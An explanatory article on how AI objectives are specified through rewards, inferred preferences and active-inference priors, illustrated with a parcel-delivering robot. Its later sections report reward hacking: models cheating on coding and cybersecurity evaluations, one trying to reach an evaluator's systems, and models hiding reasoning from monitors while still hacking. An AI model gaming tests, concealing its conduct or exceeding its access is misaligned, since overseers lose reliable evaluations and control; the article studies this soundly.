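# Reward functions and inferred priors as ways of specifying AI objectives

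## Three ways to tell an agent what to pursue

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Its objective is the part of its design that determines which outcomes it pursues. A designer can specify an objective by writing a reward, a number for the agent to make as large as possible. The designer can also have the agent estimate an objective from what people do or choose. A third way is to write a probability distribution over what the agent should expect to observe, and build the agent to make those expectations come true through its actions. Rewards are the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind many game-playing programs, and developers of chat assistants combine them with estimates of what people prefer. The distribution over expected observations comes from active inference, a framework that began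 in theoretical neuroscience and has since been applied to robots by engineers.

A small example shows how the three differ. A robot has to carry one parcel from a mail room to a desk, and it chooses once between two routes. The trip ends in either "delivered", with reward 1, or "not delivered", with reward 0. Route 1 always delivers, while route 2 delivers 70% of the time because a door on the way sometimes jams. The routes are otherwise identical, so anyone who wants the parcel to arrive would send the robot along route 1. A specification that leads the robot down route 2 is therefore flawed. Even a distribution that favours delivery can lead it there, depending on how strongly it favours delivery.

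### States, observations and policies

The state is everything about the world that matters to the decision, such as where the robot is, where the parcel is, and whether the door works. An action is a move the agent can make. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed. A random policy gives each action a probability. Papers on active inference often use "policy" for a fixed list of actions, such as "left, left, forward". Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, avoid confusion by calling such a list an action sequence. Unlike an action sequence, a policy can send the robot back when it finds the door jammed. The two are equivalent for a robot that chooses only once.

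Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues use, this consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a number of time steps, a probability for each starting state, a reward $R(s)$ for each state $s$, and the probabilities

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

of arriving in each state given the previous state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent's problem is to find the policy under which the expected value of the summed reward is greatest. An expected value is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: a corridor that takes four minutes to cross half the time and ten minutes the other half has an expected crossing time of seven.

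Robots rarely perceive the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation $o$, such as a camera image or the beep of a scanner, and the description also includes the probability $P(o \mid s)$ of each observation in each state. The usual definition of a POMDP includes a reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, leave it out because active inference expresses the objective as a distribution over states or observations. They add that a designer can restore the reward by treating it as another observation.

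### Belief, surprise and divergence

An agent that cannot see the state has to estimate it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate when evidence arrives:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

The prior, $P(s)$, is the probability of the state before the observation, and the posterior, $P(s \mid o)$, is its probability afterwards. Suppose the robot's prior is 0.5 for the north corridor and 0.5 for the south, and its camera then detects a red door, which it does 90% of the time in the north corridor and 30% of the time in the south. The posterior for north is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$, or 0.75.

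Surprise is the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, $-\ln P(o)$, measured in nats. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. The term is technical and, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, does not imply that the agent experiences anything.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over the same outcomes:

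$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise from forecasting with $Q$ when outcomes follow $P$. Suppose a lift works on 90% of days and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is $0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is infinite when $Q$ gives probability zero to something that can happen under $P$, so a designer who builds an objective on KL divergence should be careful about setting probabilities in $Q$ to zero.

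### Reward, inference and distribution

The case for reward rests on the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this the reward hypothesis. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) quote it in *Active inference* and object that it is circular. A person goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person goes to the café. The objection has some force against reward as an explanation of what animals do, but much less when a designer sets the number in advance, as with the parcel robot's 1 and 0. The designer's difficulty is choosing a number that is high in all the right cases and in no others.

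In preference learning, the agent or its training process estimates an objective from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, so the designer doesn't have to specify it directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two texts they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgements, then train a language model to score well on it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), both methods rest on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The result is therefore usually still a reward function, but one that is estimated from data and subject to error.

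In active inference the designer writes a preference prior, usually written $C$. For the robot, $C$ might give "delivered" a probability of 0.95 and "not delivered" 0.05. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and uses a score called expected free energy to pick a plan whose predicted outcomes lie close to $C$. Sajid and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to meet outcomes in proportion to their probability under $C$. They concede that the contrast is in one sense false, since one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference prior, or the reverse, and some reinforcement learning algorithms also match distributions.

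A designer can also estimate $C$ instead of writing it by hand. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) estimates it from expert behaviour and presents this as a new approach to inverse reinforcement learning. A preference prior that comes from behaviour or experience is an inferred prior. The designer therefore has to decide both whether to express the objective as a reward or a distribution and whether to write it or estimate it.

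### Three things called a prior

The word "prior" causes trouble in this literature because it names three different objects.

A prior over reward functions belongs to preference learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assign a probability to each candidate reward function and combine these probabilities with an expert's actions to get a posterior over the candidates. If one candidate rewards delivery and another rewards a walk past the window on route 2, then watching a colleague take every parcel by route 1 shifts probability towards the first. Like an ordinary prior, this one represents the program's assumptions about people before it has data, and its influence fades with enough informative data.

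A preference prior, unlike a forecast, usually stays fixed when outcomes fall short of it. If the parcel robot fails on ten trips in a row, its forecast of delivery by that route should fall, but its $C$ stays at 0.95, and the growing gap between forecast and preference counts against the route. Torresan and colleagues contrast the agent's beliefs, which it updates at every step, with its fixed preference distribution, which someone has to supply in advance because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they ought to do. There are exceptions, such as the agents that Sajid and colleagues let acquire preferences from experience, but within a given decision the agent treats $C$ as fixed and acts to make the world match it.

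Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, invoke the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs aim to fit the world and desires aim to make the world fit them. They put preference priors on the side of desire. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) makes a similar division, in which perception keeps the agent's model consistent with past observations and action brings future observations into line with the model. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) separates the two less sharply. It attaches rewards to outcomes but treats preferences as an attribute of the agent's beliefs, and its preference prior biases the agent's model so that moving into preferred states appears less surprising. The distinction matters to a designer because, if a high $C$ for "delivered" influenced the robot's forecast, the robot would underestimate how often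 the door on route 2 jams.

The base-model prior is specific to language models. A pretrained language model, trained only to imitate a large body of text, assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers who then train it on a reward usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the pretrained model, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that the best policy under this objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The reward can therefore move the policy away from this prior, and $\lambda$ controls how far. The prior also does not describe what anyone wants. A base model reproduces the offensive and dishonest parts of its training text along with the rest, and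 developers use the further training partly to remove them.

### Target states and success metrics

"Goal" is also ambiguous, which affects what a designer can hope to control. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, which represent how good a state is. For a reinforcement learning agent, the success metric is the output of the reward function, and the target states are whatever states its trained policy heads for. "Success" here means success by the agent's own score, which may differ from the designer's idea of success. The designer writes the metric but cares about the targets, and on this account misalignment is a difference between the targets the designer intended and the ones the agent acquired.

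Suppose the parcel robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a scanner at the desk reads the parcel's barcode. A robot trained on this reward may take the parcel to the desk, or it may take a photocopy of the label. Both policies earn the reward every time, so the reward doesn't favour the one the designer intended.

A preference prior seems to offer a way around this, because the designer writes the target itself. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) makes a related case for thinking of goals as models of how the agent wants the world to be, built like its models of how the world is. We can then talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which a bare reward function does not allow. In Ngo's example, an architect may have a detailed ideal of a finished cathedral but no sensible way to score every building that falls short of it. He calls the idea inchoate, and it gives only limited help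 with the parcel robot. If $C$ is a distribution over observations, the target is a beep from the scanner, which the photocopy also produces. If $C$ is a distribution over states, the target is a parcel on the desk, as the designer intended, but the robot still has to infer from the scanner whether the parcel is there.

### What a specification has to survive

Even a specification that works in theory will rely on noisy data, because people misjudge, press the wrong button, and disagree. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from several projects that trained language models on human feedback. Pairs of paid annotators agreed on 68% of comparisons in one project and 72% in another, and annotators agreed with the researchers on between 63% and 77%. If each comparison has a right answer and the errors are random, more data will average them out. But some of the disagreement probably reflects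 people wanting different things, in which case there is no single right answer for the average to approach.

More data does not correct an error in the objective. An agent rewarded for scanning barcodes is still not rewarded for delivery after a million scans. Such an error is a case of misspecification, the general term for a mismatch between the agent's objective or model and what the designer intended or what is true of the world. The term therefore also covers a robot that wrongly takes route 2 to be 95% reliable. In preference learning, such errors can enter through the choice of whom to ask. Most of the feedback studies that Korbak and colleagues survey recruited annotators only from the United States or from the United States and Southeast Asia. A reward model fitted to those annotators' judgements may misrepresent everyone else, however many judgements it is fitted to.

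Strong optimisation magnifies small errors in the reward. The parcel robot has only two options, so it has little room to exploit a flaw. A language model chooses among an astronomical number of texts, and if the reward model overrates even a few of them, training can find those few. Maximising reward can cause problems even when the reward is correct. Korbak and colleagues show that a language model trained only to maximise reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, and they cite loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that nobody would want a model that produced only the top text, even if it were the best one. For some tasks, though, a single best output is enough. The parcel robot's designer wants it to do the best thing every time. Korbak and colleagues allow that the same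 might hold for a translation, where a reader may want only the best version, but they reply that a model that keeps its whole distribution can also indicate how uncertain it is.

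## Writing a reward function

To write a reward function, a designer decides which outcomes to score, how large each score should be, how heavily to discount later rewards, and whether to reward partial progress. The designer then trains the agent, watches what it does, and often revises these choices. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) point out in *Goals vs. Rewards* that engineers typically arrive at reward functions by trial and error, and that even reinforcement learning specialists make mistakes in them.

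### Scale and discount

The parcel robot's reward function gives 1 for delivery and 0 otherwise. Multiplying both numbers by 100 would not change which policy is best, because every policy's expected reward would grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to both numbers can change the best policy if the robot can choose how long a trip takes. For example, an extra 1 at every step would make a slow delivery earn more than a quick one.

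When a reward function scores two things, the relative sizes of the rewards matter. Suppose route 1 is so narrow that the robot always scuffs the wall. With a penalty of $c$ per scuff, route 1 is worth $1-c$ and route 2 is still worth 0.7, so the robot takes route 1 only if $c$ is below 0.3. A designer who sets $c$ to 0.2 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that five scuffs are as bad as one lost parcel. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier researchers who found it hard to set a meaningful penalty for this kind of damage.

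The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. If we ignore the scuffs and assume that route 1 takes eight steps and route 2 takes four, then with $\gamma = 0.95$, route 1 is worth $0.95^8$, or 0.66, and route 2 is worth $0.7 \times 0.95^4$, or 0.57. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 0.43 and 0.46, so the robot switches to route 2, which has the faulty door. The two routes are equally good when $\gamma$ is about 0.915. In this example, the discount factor determines how much reliability the robot gives up for speed.

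### Which goals a reward can express

Specifying an objective with a reward function assumes that some reward function matches what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis extends that assumption to "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

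Abel and colleagues examined the hypothesis in 2021 for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. A designer, Alice, has a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward that makes all of them better than every other policy. For some sets, no such reward exists. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any direction but must keep to it.

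The parcel robot shows why this fails. On every trip it passes two junctions, where it can keep left or right. The designer wants it to keep to the same side at both, so that people in the corridor can predict its path. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards at the second. The acceptable policies earn $a_L + b_L$ and $a_R + b_R$, and the unacceptable ones earn $a_L + b_R$ and $a_R + b_L$. Both pairs add up to $a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R$, so no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by including in the state at the second junction the side the robot took at the first, which makes a reward for matching sides easy to write.

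Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that fitted them exactly, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. Random sets of policies are probably odder than the goals people have, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward written for one office building may need rewriting for the next.

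### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for. They consider preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward and a discount reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

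The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the designer prefers.
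- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, rules this out. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, scales the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the step:

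$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

The utility of a history can then be built up one step at a time, as $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $r$ is the reward. The robot at the two junctions violates this axiom, because keeping left at the second junction is better if it went left at the first and worse if it went right. The theorem also implies that the preferences determine the discount $\gamma$ completely and the reward up to a positive scale factor. The discount is therefore part of the goal, and a designer with settled preferences can't choose it for convenience.

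Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose the designer wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of a collision at or below 10%. Route 1 always delivers but leads to a collision on 15% of trips, while route 2 delivers 70% of the time without collisions. Route 1 breaks the limit, so the designer prefers route 2. Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin and stays in the mail room on heads. Route 1 then leads to a collision only 7.5% of the time, which is within the limit, and delivers 50% of the time, compared with 35% for route 2. The designer therefore prefers route 1, although the coin toss affects both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit their account of goals.

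One could take that as counting against either constraints or the hypothesis. A designer who cares about the limit can keep it separate from the reward, or use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, including sets that no single reward can characterise, there is a vector of rewards that can. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressive power requires giving up at least one axiom.

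### Rewards for partial progress

Even a reward that expresses the goal perfectly may be hard to learn from. A robot that starts out moving at random will seldom reach the desk, and until it does, the reward doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

A bonus for moving towards the goal can lead an agent to go back and forth instead of reaching it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which every step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so an agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They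 rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the desk. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ the robot receives an extra

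$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting and a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses it. Stepping forward and then back gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

Over a trip of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

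because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trip ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does, so the bonuses shift every policy's expected reward by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Near-best policies stay near-best for the same reason. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy come out on top, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

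The ideal potential for each state is the expected future reward under the best policy. A designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the robot, but a rough estimate can be enough. In the grid experiments that Klassen describes, moves succeeded 80% of the time, and Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. However, shaping preserves mistakes in the underlying reward as well as good policies. If the robot is rewarded for a barcode scan at the desk, photocopying the label is among the best policies both before and after shaping.

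### A definition of reward hacking

The photocopied label is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent does well by the reward it was given and badly by the one the designer had in mind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call the written reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

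$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that remains.

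Whether the parcel robot's scanner reward is a hackable proxy depends on which policies we consider. Suppose there are only three: deliver the parcel, photocopy the label, or do nothing. Delivering and photocopying tie on the proxy, and photocopying and doing nothing tie on the true reward. The proxy never ranks a policy above one with a higher true reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. Now add a policy that delivers 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise. It scores 0.9 on both rewards, while photocopying scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks photocopying above a policy with a higher true reward, so the pair is hackable.

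Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can almost always be hacked, meaning that some change in policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When policies can be random, a designer can adjust these frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Some adjustment will raise one reward function's sum and lower the other's unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This remains true if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But a finite set of policies always allows some useful unhackable proxy.

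The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash up. An agent also won't necessarily hack a hackable reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposed a definition closer to what a designer worries about. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if this leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. If the current robot delivers 70% of parcels, a replacement that photocopies every label instead of delivering parcels is hacking, but one that delivers 80% and photocopies the other labels is not, although the designer might still want to know about the photocopying.

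### Cheating by language models

Developers train language models to write code partly by rewarding them when automated tests pass, which is a proxy for code that works. In June 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same system. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, in eWeek, reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but the finding is unfavorable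 to OpenAI, and Research & Development World noted that OpenAI's own report on the model also acknowledges cheating on tasks.

Telling a model not to cheat has had limited effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports results from a 2025 METR experiment that varied the model's instructions. The model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

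The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* interprets this to mean that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on its capability. When staff asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

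These tests examine finished models, which receive no reward during testing, so they show a habit but give only indirect evidence of where it came from. Rogero describes a case, taken from OpenAI's own account, in which a habit can be traced to a particular reward. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona and used a learned reward model to encourage it. That model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that didn't. The trained models learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

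### How well people write rewards

Rani and colleagues tested whether people without training in AI specify objectives better by describing the result they want than by assigning numbers. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. This group then specified two objectives that would produce each behaviour: a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, by filling in a grid of scores. The other fifteen saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

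In the first round, participants wrote correct rewards far more often than correct goals. Many listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. The researchers then ran two follow-ups. In one, five people watched videos that showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, fifteen people used a simpler way of assigning scores in the suitcase task.

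| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Specifying, clearer videos | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Specifying, simpler scores | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

People still preferred goals. In the main study, those who specified objectives took about 1.8 times as long to write a reward as a goal, and 87% of them found goals easier. They also rated rewards as more demanding, at 12.7 on a 20-point workload scale compared with 9.4 for goals.

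The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy either way. The tasks were also small and predictable, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each. More importantly, participants had already seen the behaviour they were meant to produce. The designer of the parcel robot has to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, such as photocopying a label, and the study did not test that skill.

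### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Every reward described so far depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls such rewards "behaviorist" in *Reward Function Design*, a LessWrong post. Other rewards also depend on what the agent is thinking. A curiosity bonus is a simple example, because how new a situation is depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes believes much of human social motivation works this way. A person can feel proud or guilty just by imagining how a friend would react.

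Byrnes objects to behaviourist rewards because they make a penalty for lying or stealing indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the parcel robot loses 1 point whenever someone at the desk reports a damaged parcel. It can avoid the penalty by handling parcels gently, or by setting damaged ones down with the dented side against the wall. Byrnes argues that a capable agent will learn to hide the damage, and that this will generalise to scheming, by which he means acting cooperative while looking for opportunities to do something disastrous.

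The first part of the argument is sound, since a reward can't favour honesty over concealment when both produce the same reports. The second part is a forecast, mainly about a future kind of AI that learns as Byrnes thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He doesn't yet have a better reward function. The closest developers have come is to monitor the reasoning that models write before answering and make the monitor's verdict part of the reward. According to Rogero, this can lead models to disguise their reasoning while they continue hacking the reward. But written reasoning is an output that the model can adjust, so the result is weaker evidence against rewards based on a model's internal activity.

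## Inferring an objective from human choices

A designer who can't write a good reward may still be able to demonstrate the task, say which of two attempts was better, or write a rough reward for the agent to treat as evidence of what the designer wants. To infer a reward from this evidence, preference learning needs a model of how people's choices depend on what they value, and many of its problems come from errors in that model.

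### Demonstrations

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that a demonstrator acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell's algorithms therefore look for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They chose this rule for convenience, and the demonstrator's actual reward may not have the widest margin.

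A robot could also copy the demonstrator's actions without estimating a reward. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to estimate the reward because the robot can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. If builders close route 1, a parcel robot that has inferred that delivery is good can work out that it should try route 2, but one that has only copied a colleague's habit of taking route 1 has no basis for choosing another route.

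Ramachandran and Amir also allow the demonstrator to make mistakes. In their model, a person in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\kappa Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on. The rationality level, $\kappa$, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\kappa = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and when $\kappa$ is large the person almost always picks the best one. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The model also assumes that the person isn't experimenting and doesn't change policy over time, so the probability of a series of choices is the product of the probability of each choice.

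### One update, with the right and the wrong κ

Suppose a colleague can leave a parcel on the recipient's desk (A) or in a locker (B). Under one candidate reward, the desk is worth 1 more than the locker, and under the other it is worth 1 less. The robot starts with 50% on each. If $\kappa = 2$, a colleague with the first reward chooses the desk with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88, and a colleague with the second does so with probability 0.12. The robot then sees the colleague choose the desk, and Bayes' rule gives

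$$P(R_1 \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

Now suppose the modeller wrongly assumes $\kappa = 10$. The same single choice raises the probability of the first candidate to 99.995%. But a colleague who prefers the locker and whose $\kappa$ is really 2 still picks the desk 12% of the time, and if that happened on the first choice, the robot would be almost certain of the wrong reward.

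Each choice of the desk adds $\kappa$ to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first candidate, and each choice of the locker subtracts $\kappa$. Overestimating $\kappa$ therefore exaggerates the evidence without changing its direction. With even starting odds, the robot still favours whichever candidate matches most of the choices. The exaggeration can mislead the robot when it has other information to weigh. If it has good grounds for giving the first candidate a probability of only 1%, one choice of the desk should raise that to 7%, but with $\kappa = 10$ it rises to 99.6%.

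### Acting on a posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot with a posterior over rewards loses least, on average, by following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. This holds because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the totals over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. After the update with $\kappa = 2$, the mean advantage of the desk is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$, so the robot uses the desk.

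With more than a few states, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm samples from it by taking a random walk through candidate rewards, and it saves time by recomputing the best policy only when a step changes it. In their tests on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. Some of the simulated demonstrators had nearly finished learning, and others planned a limited number of steps ahead. Both kinds were imperfect but were trying to maximise the reward, so the experiment gives little indication of how well the method would work with human errors. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor, ValueWalk, which also recovers a posterior over rewards.

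The prior also lets a designer encode knowledge of the task. If a few states are goals and the rest hardly matter, the designer can use a prior that favours very high and very low rewards over middling ones.

### Comparisons and reward models

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. For each comparison, a person watched two clips of one or two seconds and picked the better one, judged them equal, or declined to compare them.

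A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers. It gives every step of a clip a score $\hat r$. If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the sum over clip $\sigma$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which was published in 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. It describes a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options with $\kappa = 1$. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make people's answers as unsurprising as possible. If the network gives an option an 88% chance, the surprise is 0.13 nats when the person chooses it and 2.13 nats when they choose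 the other. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to average zero.

Their system trained the agent on the predicted reward while people compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent reached situations that the reward model had never learned to score. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

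The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. Its results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

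Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. With this assumption, one choice of the desk would have raised the parcel robot's probability for the first candidate to only 95%, even with $\kappa$ wrongly set to 10.

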